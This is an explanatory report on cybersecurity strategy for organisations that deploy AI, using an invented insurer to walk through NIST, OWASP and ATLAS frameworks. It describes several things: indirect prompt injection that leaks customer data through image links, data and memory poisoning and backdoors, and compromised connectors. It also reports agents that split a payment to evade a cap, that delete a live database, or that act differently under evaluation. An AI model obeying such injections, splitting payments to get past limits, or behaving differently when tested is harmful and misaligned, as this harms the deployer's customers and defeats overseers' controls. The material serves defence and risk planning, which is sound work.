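# Cybersecurity strategy for organisations that deploy AI: the frameworks and the evidence behind them

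## What a cybersecurity strategy is and what deploying AI changes

Cybersecurity is the work of protecting computer systems, and the information in them, from attack, misuse and failure. An organisation's cybersecurity strategy is its plan for doing this with limited money and staff. It sets out which systems and data matter most, how much risk the leadership will accept, which protective measures to pay for, and how the organisation will check that they work. Many banks, hospitals and manufacturers that already had such strategies now also use AI systems built on large language models, which produce text by predicting what comes next. Standards bodies and security agencies have published a good deal of advice on how a strategy should change as a result.

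The example is an invented insurer that runs three AI systems. One is an AI agent, a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools such as email, databases or code.

| System | What it reads | What it can do | Who built it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot | Questions from anyone who visits the website | Answer questions about policies and claims | An outside company, which sells it ready-made |
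| Staff assistant | Employees' mail and files | Search, summarise and draft | An outside company, as part of its office software |
| Claims agent | Documents that claimants send in | Approve payments | The insurer's own developers, on a model that an outside company hosts |

An insurer whose agent already approves payments is ahead of most of its market, but not by much. EIOPA, the European insurance supervisor, surveyed 347 companies in 25 countries for its *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026). Nearly two-thirds already used generative AI, though most were still at the proof-of-concept stage. Only 84 of the 957 uses they described were agents, according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026). Some companies already had chatbots that inform customers about claims, but they expected wider use of agents in claims handling to take three to five years.

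### Risk, controls and frameworks

Security specialists use the word risk in a fairly exact sense. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) keeps an online glossary of definitions from its publications, and most of those under *risk* define it as a function of the harm an event would do and the likelihood that it happens. The *Cybersecurity Risk* entry narrows the events to losses of confidentiality (someone reads what they should not), integrity (someone alters data or a system) and availability (people who need a system cannot use it).

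The simplest such function is likelihood times impact. Suppose the insurer estimates a 5 per cent chance each year that its claims agent makes one wrongful payment of €40,000. The expected loss is 0.05 × €40,000, or €2,000 a year. A control is a technical or organisational measure that lowers the likelihood or the impact. If a second approval by an employee cuts the chance to 1 per cent, the expected loss falls to €400, so by this measure the approval is worth up to €1,600 a year. A €10,000 cap on the agent's payments would leave the chance at 5 per cent but cut the expected loss to €500. A 0.05 per cent chance of losing €4 million also has an expected loss of €2,000 a year, but few boards would regard it as the same problem as the wrongful payment. The leadership therefore has to state its risk appetite separately, meaning the kind and amount of risk it will take on in pursuit of its business.

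A framework is a published, organised set of security outcomes, controls or management duties that an organisation can adopt, but it is not a strategy. The Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 (NIST, 2024) lists outcomes for organisations of every size and sector, and leaves each organisation to choose which to pursue and how. NIST also names four ways to handle a risk, and the insurer could apply any of them to its claims agent. It could mitigate the risk with the controls above, transfer some of it by buying insurance of its own, avoid it by letting the agent recommend payments but not approve them, or accept it.

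### How an organisation builds a strategy

The usual steps in a cybersecurity strategy are an inventory, a threat assessment, descriptions of the current and target states, an analysis of the gap between them, a budget, testing and review. NIST's framework connects these steps through organisational profiles. A current profile records which of the framework's outcomes the organisation achieves, and to what extent. A target profile records and prioritises the outcomes the organisation has chosen to achieve, taking account of changes it expects, such as the adoption of new technology.

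Inventory comes early because an organisation cannot protect systems it does not know about. NIST's outcomes include up-to-date lists of hardware, software, data and supplier services, with the most important assets marked. AI tools that staff use without the organisation's approval, commonly called shadow AI, are difficult to list. If an employee at the insurer pastes a customer's letter into an unapproved free chatbot, the letter leaves the organisation and no list shows where it went. The threat assessment then records, for each important asset, who or what could harm it, how likely that is and how much damage it would do.

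In a companion guide, NIST (2024) illustrates the profiles with a sample row on configuration management, the practice of giving every system approved settings and controlling changes to them. In the current half of the row, an imaginary organisation has a policy, but its system owners follow it informally, some systems have no approved settings, and unauthorised changes may go unnoticed. The organisation rates itself 3 out of 5. In the target half, which is marked as a high priority, each division has its own plan and applies the approved settings before a system goes live, and monitoring software opens a ticket whenever a system departs from them. The organisation uses the gap between the two halves to write an action plan that gives every improvement a priority, an owner, a deadline and resources. Organisations can use AI for some of this paperwork. MeriTalk's *NIST Drafts Guide for Using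 AI in Cyber Framework Assessments* describes a NIST draft from August 2026 with sample prompts for turning documents and interview notes into a first current profile, which qualified staff should then review.

The priorities guide the budget by showing which parts of the security programme should get more money and which less. Testing whether the strategy works is harder to do well. In its companion guide, NIST judges a plan and its controls by changes in the likelihood and impact of risks. This standard is demanding because an organisation can complete every item on its plan and raise its rating from 3 to 5 without learning whether attacks have become less likely to succeed. For rare events, its own records may show nothing for years, so it has to rely on tests, exercises and evidence that others have gathered. The leadership then reviews the results, adjusts the strategy and starts again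 with a revised target.

An organisation may keep several profiles with different scopes, and NIST gives "systems using artificial intelligence" as an example. The insurer should be careful not to draw that scope too narrowly, because its claims agent acts through the payment system and its staff assistant works with employees' mail and files, so some of the most useful controls belong to ordinary IT. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), six cyber agencies from five countries likewise advise organisations to handle AI security within their established frameworks and not as a separate discipline. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) also assume an existing security programme in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a preliminary NIST draft that adapts the framework to AI.

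### What AI changes

A language model receives the organisation's instructions and a stranger's text as one sequence and predicts how it continues, so an attacker can write text that makes the model follow their instructions. This is called prompt injection, and it is indirect when the attacker hides the text in content that the model reads. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruitment system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may do so. Databases have a similar vulnerability, SQL injection, but programmers can fully prevent it by writing queries in a form that never treats input as a command. David C thinks there may never be such a fix for language models. An organisation would then have to manage the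 remaining risk through design, and if it cannot tolerate what is left, a language model may be the wrong tool. All three of the insurer's systems read text from outsiders, including the staff assistant, because anyone can email an employee.

AI systems are also harder to predict. Megas and colleagues describe their behaviour and weaknesses as more dependent on context, more opaque and harder to diagnose than those of other computer systems, and some of the weaknesses are inherent in the model or its training data. The six agencies add that an agent may act differently on prompts that look identical, and that some agents change their behaviour during evaluation. Passing a test once is therefore much weaker evidence for an agent than for ordinary software, which will usually pass the same test again. A strategy that tests systems only before launch will miss more problems when those systems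 include AI.

Because AI agents can behave unpredictably, they can cause harm that the usual idea of a security incident doesn't cover. In October 2026 three US agencies published practices for handling what they call control incidents, in which an agent takes significant actions, such as unauthorised financial transactions, that nobody instructed and that break the limits its operator set. (US agencies now write "super intelligence", or SI, for AI, following an executive order reported in ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.) National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the system is the target of a cybersecurity incident, whereas the AI is the source of a control incident. An action that results from prompt injection is not a control incident, because an attacker instructed it. The insurer has therefore suffered an attack if its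 claims agent pays out because of a hidden line in a claimant's letter, but a control incident if the agent exceeds its payment limit unprompted. The loss may be the same, but investigators will look for different causes, and a filter for malicious documents won't prevent a control incident. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering separate guidance for each kind of incident.

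Agents add risk because they hold real permissions. The six agencies describe an imaginary procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, whose permissions the organisation checked only once, at launch. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's access, changes contracts and approves payments. No alert goes off, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent did everything. The agencies advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad access. David C passes on a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person has. Taken strictly, the rule forbids the claims agent as the insurer has built it, because a claimant cannot approve a payment. On most readings, the agencies' advice forbids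 it too. Neither is based on measurements of how often such agents go wrong. The insurer can still decide to go ahead, but that decision is about risk appetite and belongs with its leadership, not the development team.

### What falls to the deployer and what to the provider

A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work, whoever built the system. A provider is a company that builds or hosts the model or system a deployer uses. The six agencies divide their advice roughly along this line. Their advice on designing and developing agents is mainly for developers and vendors, whose work includes training models on examples of attacks, giving each agent an identity that other systems can verify, and building in logs. Their advice on deployment and operation is for vendors and operators. In practice, the deployer decides which tasks the system gets, grants and revokes its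 permissions, chooses which actions need a person's approval, monitors the system and prepares for failures.

The insurer's design duties depend on whether it bought or built each system. It bought the chatbot and the staff assistant, so the sellers are responsible for their design, and the insurer's part is to check before buying that the sellers have met those duties. It wrote the claims agent itself on top of someone else's model, so its own developers are responsible for designing everything except the model. This mixture is common. In announcing its survey results, EIOPA (2026) reported that insurers rely heavily on outside providers, either buying finished products or building on pre-trained models. According to DLA Piper's summary, they tend to buy for general needs such as office productivity and to build for core processes.

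A deployer usually cannot retrain a provider's model or see how the provider trained it, and the provider can replace the model without renaming the service. The deployer's influence comes mostly from choosing the supplier and from the contract. The supplier outcomes in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework include due diligence before signing, security requirements in the contract, monitoring while it runs, supplier involvement in incident plans, and provisions for after the contract ends. These measures do not transfer the harm to the supplier. If an insurer's chatbot leaks a customer's file, the customer will complain to the insurer, regardless of who must pay under the contract. Insurers seem to have made partial progress on AI governance. In EIOPA's survey, 49 per cent had a dedicated AI policy, up from a quarter in 2023, but DLA Piper notes that far fewer had a full system of governance behind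 it.

### Kinds of evidence

*Applying a Practical, Evidence-Based Approach to Cybersecurity Controls*, from CACR, a cybersecurity research centre at Indiana University, reports a significant lack of research on which security controls work and criticises standards that list controls without evidence for them. To make a short list for local governments, the centre discarded every source that did not document its method, including many from governments, which left three. It scored each safeguard by how many of the three supported it and kept the top twelve, among them multi-factor login, restricted administrator accounts and isolated backups. Agreement between three different methods is some evidence for a safeguard, but the score doesn't estimate how much harm each one prevents. None of the twelve is specific to AI.

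The expected yearly loss from attacks on the claims agent is the number of attempts, times the share that succeed, times the loss from each success. With 30 malicious documents a year, a 2 per cent success rate and €5,000 lost each time, that is €3,000. If attackers who adapt to the insurer's defences succeed 40 per cent of the time, it is €60,000. Measurements of live systems provide evidence on the number of attempts, experiments on the success rate, and insurance data and incident reports on the loss from each success. For AI, hardly any study covers all three.

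| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expert judgement | What do experienced people recommend where nobody has measured? | Experts often draw on the same sources, so their agreement can count for less than it seems |
| Theory | What can a defence guarantee, and how much is worth spending, under stated assumptions? | The assumptions may not hold in a real organisation |
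| Experiments | How often does a given attack beat a given defence? | Real attackers revise their methods, and test attacks often stay fixed |
| Measurements of live systems | How many systems have a weakness, and how often do attackers try it? | Researchers see only the systems they can reach |
| Surveys and insurance data | Do organisations with a given control lose less? | Organisations that adopt one control tend to be careful in other ways too |
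| Incident reports | Can this failure happen, and how does it unfold? | Many incidents stay private, so the reports give no reliable rate |

The date of a study matters more in AI security than in most of cybersecurity. An attack success rate is measured on a particular model with a particular set of attacks, and it may no longer hold once the provider releases a new version or attackers find a better method.

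## The threats that AI deployment adds

A threat assessment starts from a list of things that can go wrong, and several organisations maintain such lists for AI systems. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for software developers, has one top ten for applications built on language models and another for agents. The US research organisation MITRE maintains ATLAS, a database of attack methods, and NIST has a classification of attacks on machine learning. These sources overlap enough that their contents can be grouped into seven threats that matter to a deployer. Some of the seven are existing security weaknesses that also occur in AI systems, and the insurer may already have controls for them.

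### Prompt injection

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the system's user. A chatbot's developer writes standing instructions, called the system prompt, and the software puts them before the user's text, so that text can override them. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the NIST classification (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts the manual methods into two groups. Some exploit the conflict between the model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse harmful requests. Others put a request in a form that the model can process but its safety training did not cover, such as a less common language. Attackers can also automate the search by having one model write attempts and another judge how well each one worked.

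An insurer's chatbot might have a system prompt that includes the amount below which claims skip a fraud check. A visitor who gets the chatbot to repeat the prompt learns how much they can claim without triggering the check. OWASP advises developers to assume that users can discover everything in the system prompt, according to a vendor's guide, Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). The fraud threshold belongs in ordinary software that the chatbot cannot read.

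An attacker can use indirect injection without an account, as long as they control something that the model will read. For example, an attacker emails an employee of the insurer and hides instructions in the message. Days later, the employee asks the staff assistant to summarise the week's mail. The assistant follows the hidden instructions, searches the employee's files for customer data and writes what it finds into the web address of an image in its summary. The mail program fetches the image automatically, which sends the data to the attacker's server without the employee clicking on anything.

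Simon Willison calls the combination that makes this possible the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* describes a rule from Meta that an agent working without human approval may have no more than two of the three. The staff assistant has all three as soon as its output can load an outside image. The claims agent is in a similar position, and attackers can hide instructions for it in images, such as a photograph of a dented car, as well as in letters.

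Vassilev and colleagues list indirect injection as a threat to confidentiality (which they call privacy), integrity and availability. A hidden instruction could make the claims agent disclose another claimant's file, approve a false claim, or delay real claims by repeating a pointless task. Software that mistakes data for commands is an old weakness, but indirect injection has no equivalent of the fix that works for SQL injection.

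### Poisoned data, documents and memory

A model learns from examples, so an attacker who can plant examples can change what it learns. Developers of large models take much of their data from the web, and some datasets are lists of web addresses. Vassilev and colleagues point out that an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. Poisoning a small share of the data can be enough. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a chosen word or phrase appears in its input, so testers who do not know the trigger see nothing wrong. Researchers have found some backdoors that survive later safety training and others that survive fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of data.

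The insurer would face this problem more directly if it fine-tuned a model on its own past claims, since fraudsters wrote some of them.

Reference documents are easier for attackers to reach. Many AI systems search a store of documents and add the passages they find to the model's input, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. If the staff assistant draws on a shared folder that every contractor can edit, one false page about when to waive an inspection will affect the answer for everyone who asks. The model itself doesn't change, so the insurer can fix the problem by deleting the page, if somebody finds it.

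Some agents also keep notes between sessions. Suppose a claimant's letter contains an injection that makes the claims agent record that invoices from a certain garage need no checking. That single injection then affects every later claim from the garage, even if the letter is deleted.

Poisoning mainly harms integrity, although a backdoor can also serve to steal data, and enough bad data can make a system unusable. Poisoning documents or memory is ordinary tampering, and access rights and change logs help against it. Poisoning training data is a new kind of tampering, which leaves no altered line of code for a reviewer to find. *STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) adapts a classic checklist of software threats to AI, and under tampering it replaces modified code with statistical contamination of the training data.

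### Compromised models, connectors and providers

An AI system depends on parts that other people make, including the model, the library that calls it and the connectors that let the model use email or a database. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to tools. An attacker can corrupt one of these parts and wait for deployers to install it. Help Net Security mentions one connector that had fifteen clean versions before an update added a line of code that sent data out.

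The insurer's claims agent might use a free connector of this kind to read the claims inbox. After a malicious update, the connector would also send every claimant's letter and medical report to the attacker. Testing the model would not reveal the theft, because the model would still work correctly. The insurer's usual defence is to review updates before installing them, which is hard when updates are frequent. Of 53 agent projects that OWASP tracks, seven release new versions at least daily.

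The model itself can also be corrupted. An attacker can publish a useful pre-trained model that contains a backdoor. A checksum proves that the insurer downloaded the file the publisher released, and a scanner may find known flaws in that file, but neither shows how the model will behave when an input triggers the backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues suggest treating models as untrusted components and designing the application so that bad output can do little damage.

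The provider of a hosted model receives every prompt that the claims agent sends, so a break-in at the provider could reveal the insurer's claims, and an outage there would stop the agent. Compromised components can harm confidentiality, integrity and availability. Apart from backdoors in models, these are familiar software supply chain problems, and the insurer's existing rules for suppliers and updates apply to them.

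### Leakage through prompts, outputs and shadow AI

Confidential data can leak through what staff enter into an AI system and through what the system outputs. In the simplest case, an employee pastes a customer's letter into an unapproved chatbot. Only 37 per cent of organisations in IBM data cited by Help Net Security had a policy for detecting such unapproved use, known as shadow AI.

An AI system can leak information through its outputs without anyone breaking a rule. Suppose a manager at the insurer once saved a list of planned redundancies in a folder that the whole company can open, and nobody noticed for years. Then an employee asks the staff assistant about next year's staffing and gets a summary of the list. The folder's permissions had always been wrong, but the list had stayed private because nobody knew where to look. Systems that serve many people can also carry data from one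 user to another. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* describes sensitive information that users enter by accident and that later appears in interactions with other users.

Data leakage harms confidentiality, and it predates language models, as staff were already sending files to unapproved web services. An AI assistant makes existing mistakes in access rights much easier to exploit, even by people who mean no harm. Correcting those rights before switching the assistant on is ordinary IT work.

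### Excessive permissions and shared credentials

OWASP calls this threat excessive agency and attributes it to excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy. The claims agent could have all three faults. Its database connector may be able to delete records when the agent only needs to read them. Its account may open every claim when the agent only needs the one it is working on. It may also approve payments that a person should see first. These faults do no harm by themselves, but they increase the damage that an injection, a poisoned note or a plain error can do. That damage may be to confidentiality, integrity or availability, depending on what the agent can reach.

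Shared credentials increase the risk. If the claims agent and two other programs log in to the payment system with the same key, the insurer cannot tell from the logs which of them made a payment, and an attacker who steals the key gets the permissions of all three. The insurer also cannot revoke the key for one program without cutting off the others.

An agent's budget is also a kind of permission, because one request can set off long chains of model calls, database queries and retries. Processing an awkward file may therefore cost the insurer far more than the claimant spent sending it. This can exhaust the budget or slow the service for everyone else. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told the security company ReversingLabs that limiting the number of requests is no longer enough, and recommended limits on steps and tool calls, with automatic cut-offs.

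Accounts with too much access are an old problem in IT, and the remedy is least privilege, which means giving a user or system only the access its task needs. Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, disagrees with the emphasis on restricting access. He told ReversingLabs that an agent's behaviour is new on every run, so nobody can approve it in advance, and that restricting agents limits how well they can find and repair their own faults. He would focus on detecting failures quickly and letting the system adapt. This is reasonable where mistakes are easy to reverse, as with a draft letter. But a payment to a fraudster's account is usually gone by the time anyone detects it, so restrictions should come first for the claims agent.

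### Agents that overstep with no attacker

Suppose the insurer caps each payment at €10,000 and tells the claims agent to clear a backlog by Friday. A valid claim for €14,000 arrives. The agent pays it in two parts of €7,000, and the payment system accepts both because each is under the cap. The agent got around the cap to complete its task, using permissions it already had and without anyone planting an instruction. This is a control incident as US agencies now use the term.

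A model can also cause harm through simple error. It can state something false fluently, and when it only answers questions, a person may catch the mistake. OWASP warns that when the model's output feeds a tool, the tool acts on the wrong answer. The claims agent might misread a surveyor's report, conclude that a house is a total loss and order the full payment.

Such failures mostly harm integrity, but they also harm availability when an agent deletes something, as a coding assistant did to a live database in a case that Help Net Security recounts. The threat is largely new. When ordinary software fails without an attacker, its developers can usually find and correct the faulty instruction. An agent that works around a limit has no such instruction to correct, and it may find a different workaround next time. OWASP's report on agents, which Help Net Security summarises, argues that safety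 and security teams should work on the threat together, because a hijacked agent would use the same permissions as one that oversteps unprompted. That argument holds for limits on permissions, which work whatever the cause.

### Extraction of a model or its training data

Anyone who can query a model learns a little about it from each answer, even if the company that trained it wants to keep it secret. In model extraction, an attacker sends many queries and uses the answers to build a copy. Vassilev and colleagues report that extracting an exact copy is impossible and that even a copy that behaves the same is generally very hard to compute. Researchers have nevertheless extracted usable copies of simpler models from online services. Attackers often want a copy so they can study it and prepare attacks on the original.

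Models memorise some of their training data, and an attacker can sometimes extract a memorised passage by prompting the model to continue it. Membership inference is a more modest attack that tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. The simplest version uses the model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a text. The loss for one word is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that word. A word with a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and a word with a probability of 0.1 has a loss of 2.30. Training lowers the loss on the training examples, so the attacker guesses that a record was among them if its average loss is below a threshold, such as the average loss over all the training data.

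Guessing that a record was in the training data because the model predicts it easily is a crude method, since a letter full of stock phrases is easy to predict whether or not the model was trained on it. Later versions of the attack set a separate threshold for each record, or compare the model with others that the attacker has trained with and without that record. If an insurer fine-tuned a model on claims for a rare illness, a correct guess that one person's record was in the training data would disclose the diagnosis, even if the model never reproduced any of the file.

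These attacks harm confidentiality. Stealing trade secrets is old, and statisticians knew how to trace a person in published genetic statistics before language models were attacked this way, but doing either through a chat window is new. For the insurer, this is the smallest of the seven threats as long as it trains no models, because the model and most of the training data belong to its providers. Its own systems could reveal the data it adds later.

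### How the catalogues differ

OWASP (2026) published its current list of risks for language-model applications in August. Earlier editions were based on a vote among practitioners. For this one, the project also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and used automatic classifiers to sort the 6,639 that had enough detail. The vote counts for three-quarters of the ranking and the incident record for one-quarter. If both were scored from 0 to 100, a risk that scored 100 on votes and 0 on incidents would get 75 points, while one that scored 60 on votes and 100 on incidents would get 70. Incident data can therefore change the rank of a risk that practitioners have misjudged, but it rarely outweighs a strong vote.

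Prompt injection kept first place in this way, although it would have dropped out of the top ten on the incident record alone. OWASP attributes the low incident count to a "defense effect", in which teams fight injection so hard that few clean cases reach a public database. Invicti takes the low count as proof that the defences work, but it cannot prove that, because a vulnerability database records flaws in products. An injection against one insurer's agent may leave no product flaw to report, or the insurer may never notice it. Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the practitioner vote but near the top on the incident record, and finished seventh. Sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, which finished second and third, ranked similarly in both.

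OWASP published its list for agents in December 2025. Its other list covers models that are components of an application, while the agents list covers models that act by themselves, so the insurer needs both for its claims agent. Fidelis Security, a vendor, says more than 100 practitioners, researchers and vendors contributed to the agents list. The same OWASP initiative maintains a longer taxonomy of 17 threats. Another vendor, NeuralTrust, says each of the ten entries in the agents list has a documented incident behind it, but a single incident is no reason to rank one failure above another.

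ATLAS does not rank threats. It is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's older database of ordinary cyberattacks, and covers tactics (what the attacker wants at each stage), techniques (how they get it), mitigations and case studies. It grew from 15 tactics and 66 techniques in September 2025 (MITRE ATLAS, *Updates*, 2025) to 16 and 84 by November (Vectra AI, *MITRE ATLAS explained*). *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes monthly releases and a process for outsiders to propose entries. Sixteen companies, including five banks, contributed to the latest phase. ATLAS includes techniques that nobody has yet used in a real attack, and it records how strong the evidence for each technique is. "Feasible", for example, means that a technique has worked in a research or academic setting. A filter separates emerging threats from mature ones,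 and a small security team will need it to get through the list.

NIST published its classification in March 2025 and had issued no newer edition by November 2026. Vassilev and colleagues built it from a literature review, conversations with experts and their own research, so it reflects what researchers have studied more than what criminals do. They sort attacks by the attacker's goal and by what the attacker must control, such as the training data or a document that the model will read. They also cover older predictive models, which the OWASP lists leave out. If the insurer uses a model to score claims for fraud, a claimant may be able to adjust a claim in small ways until the score drops, and the NIST classification is a better guide to that attack than the OWASP lists.

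| Threat | OWASP list for applications (rank in 2026) | OWASP list for agents | NIST classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Prompt injection (1) | Agent goal hijack | Direct prompting attacks, indirect prompt injection |
| Poisoning | Data and model poisoning (5), vector and embedding weaknesses (9) | Memory and context poisoning | Data poisoning |
| Compromised components | Supply chain (4) | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Supply chain attacks |
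| Leakage | Sensitive information disclosure (2), hidden context exposure (8) | No separate entry | Prompt extraction, leaks from user interactions |
| Excessive permissions | Excessive agency (3) | Tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse | Compromise of connected resources |
| Overstepping agents | Excessive agency (3), misinformation (7) | Rogue agents | Out of scope |
| Extraction | Unbounded consumption (6), in part | No separate entry | Model extraction, training data extraction, membership inference |

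The catalogues disagree most about failures without an attacker. Vassilev and colleagues explicitly exclude them. ATLAS largely does too, which Huwyler (2025) criticises in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*. An insurer that used only those two catalogues would leave the €14,000 claim paid in two parts off its list of threats. Huwyler sorted 133 incidents reported between May and November 2025 and put 27 per cent under unreliable outputs and 5 per cent under the supply chain. The largest group, at 61 per cent, was misuse, but his definition of misuse includes deepfakes, many of which do not involve an organisation's own AI systems. The figures are therefore better evidence for his complaint about missing categories than for any ranking of a deployer's risks.

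OWASP and NIST also treat extraction differently. OWASP removed model theft as a separate entry in 2025, as Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* notes, and now mentions model cloning under unbounded consumption. The NIST classification has several entries for extraction. The difference follows from the audience, since researchers study the model itself, while OWASP writes for people who build applications on someone else's model.

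Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025), in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, compared the catalogues on seven dimensions and found gaps in all except Cisco's own, which got a "yes" on every row. Such comparisons can also be out of date. In December 2025 their table gave ATLAS a "no" for systems with several agents or tools, although MITRE had added techniques aimed at agents two months earlier.

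### Attackers who use AI themselves

ATLAS and the other catalogues cover attacks on AI systems. Attackers also use AI against ordinary systems, which affects the insurer whether or not it deploys AI. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) used the ordinary ATT&CK database to classify a year of such cases at Anthropic.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen several incidents since September 2026 in which attackers used autonomous hacking tools, some of which led to intrusions and disruption. The tools began as software for testing one's own defences, and some are free to download. The title of the agency's advice, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), summarises the threat well. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*, the tools target default or leaked passwords, badly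 configured systems and weak programming interfaces, and do not need even known software vulnerabilities. A weakness that might have gone unnoticed for years can now be found within minutes, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*. If the insurer has a forgotten test server that still uses its factory password, it should assume that somebody will soon find it. As in any break-in, confidentiality, integrity and availability are all at risk.

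The most capable models are also getting better at breaking into networks. The UK's AI Security Institute built a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every run they completed, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. The NCSC cautions that the result does not show whether a model could evade a capable security team, but adds that the simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones.

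Defenders will also have to patch faster. The Record reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, expects a "patch wave" as people use AI tools to find flaws that have sat in common software for decades. The insurer would then have to install many urgent updates at once, with the same staff who look after its AI systems. It also cannot treat the security of those systems separately from the rest of its security, because an intruder who logs in with a leaked staff password also gets the staff assistant and can ask it where the customer files are.

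## What the main frameworks ask organisations to do

The insurer now has a list of threats and must decide what to do about them. It can draw on many published documents. Some list outcomes that an organisation should reach and leave the method open, while others list specific controls. Management standards describe how an organisation should make, record and review its decisions. Security agencies publish direct advice, and legislators impose duties backed by penalties.

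The documents also differ in force. Most are voluntary. A few are certifiable, meaning an outside auditor can check an organisation against them and issue a certificate. Only laws bind everyone they address, but a customer can write a voluntary document into a contract, and a court can use one to judge whether a company took reasonable care. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* suggests that NIST's voluntary draft profile for AI could become a benchmark of this kind for regulators and plaintiffs.

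### From "AI" to "SI" in US documents

American federal agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" where they used to write "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI", under an order President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The order, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, covers letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Agencies do not have to change regulations, contracts or historical documents that they had already issued, so NIST's draft profile of December 2025 still uses "AI", while the web page about it uses "SI".

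The order did not change what the documents cover. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* quotes its definition, under which SI means what US law already defined as artificial intelligence. That includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives people set, so a NIST document about "SI systems" applies to a simple fraud score as much as to the claims agent. The new term is likely to confuse people because, as Giella (2026) points out in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, superintelligence usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. The order also tells the president's science adviser to propose a legal definition, which could widen or replace the old one.

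| Earlier name | Current name | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber AI Profile | Cyber SI Profile | NIST's adaptation of its Cybersecurity Framework to AI |
| Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) | Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS) | NIST's selections of security controls for AI |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | A NIST centre that works on AI standards and testing |
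| AI Security Center | Super Intelligence Security Center (SISC) | A centre at the National Security Agency |
| NIST AI 100-2 | NIST SP 2400-102 (draft) | NIST's classification of attacks on machine learning |

Some agencies were still writing "AI" in early December, according to Giella, so a search for current documents has to use both terms.

### Lists of outcomes

NIST issued the Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 in February 2024. It groups outcomes under six functions. Govern covers strategy, roles and policy; Identify covers knowing one's assets and risks; Protect covers safeguards; Detect covers noticing an incident; Respond covers containing it; and Recover covers getting back to work. The functions are divided into categories and then into 106 subcategories, each describing a desired outcome in a single sentence. For example, one is that the organisation has incident response plans, communicates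 them and keeps improving them. NIST does not certify anyone against the framework.

For the Cyber AI Profile, Megas and colleagues went through all 106 subcategories and noted what AI changes in each. They wrote it for any organisation that uses AI, whether it buys or builds the systems, and also for developers and for organisations that only want to defend themselves against attackers who use AI. Their notes fall into three focus areas:

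- Secure is about protecting the AI systems that an organisation runs, together with their data and suppliers. All three of the insurer's systems belong here.
- Defend is about using AI in the organisation's own security work, for instance to sort thousands of alerts and pick out the serious ones.
- Thwart is about attacks that use AI, such as a phone call to the insurer's finance team in a cloned voice.

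The row on incident response plans shows how this works in practice. Under Secure, the advice is to prepare specific steps for AI systems, including cutting back a model's access to data, tools or networks, tracing the problem in the logs, and restoring a stable earlier version of the model. Under Defend, the steps include switching off a security model's ability to act by itself. Under Thwart, Megas and colleagues add no special steps but note that plans will need frequent updates because AI-enabled attacks move so quickly. For its claims agent, the insurer cannot restore an earlier version of a hosted model if the provider has withdrawn it, so the contract has to provide for that step.

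Each cell also has a proposed priority. A 1 means high priority, 2 means moderate and 3 means "foundational", which here marks the least urgent group, though many readers would take it to mean "first" or "most basic". Incident response plans get a 3 under Secure and Defend and a 2 under Thwart. General staff training gets a 1 under all three. Under the draft, organisations may raise or lower these priorities to suit their circumstances.

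NIST may drop the priorities. It received more than 1,400 comments on the draft, and many readers found the ranking unclear. In its *Discussion Essay* (2026), written for a working session in April, NIST listed four options and preferred to remove the priorities altogether. Its main reasons were that a hospital and a shop have different priorities, that an organisation using two NIST profiles might find the same outcome ranked differently, and that any ranking would soon be out of date. It also worried that a security team might fail to get money for something important because the profile had given it a 3.

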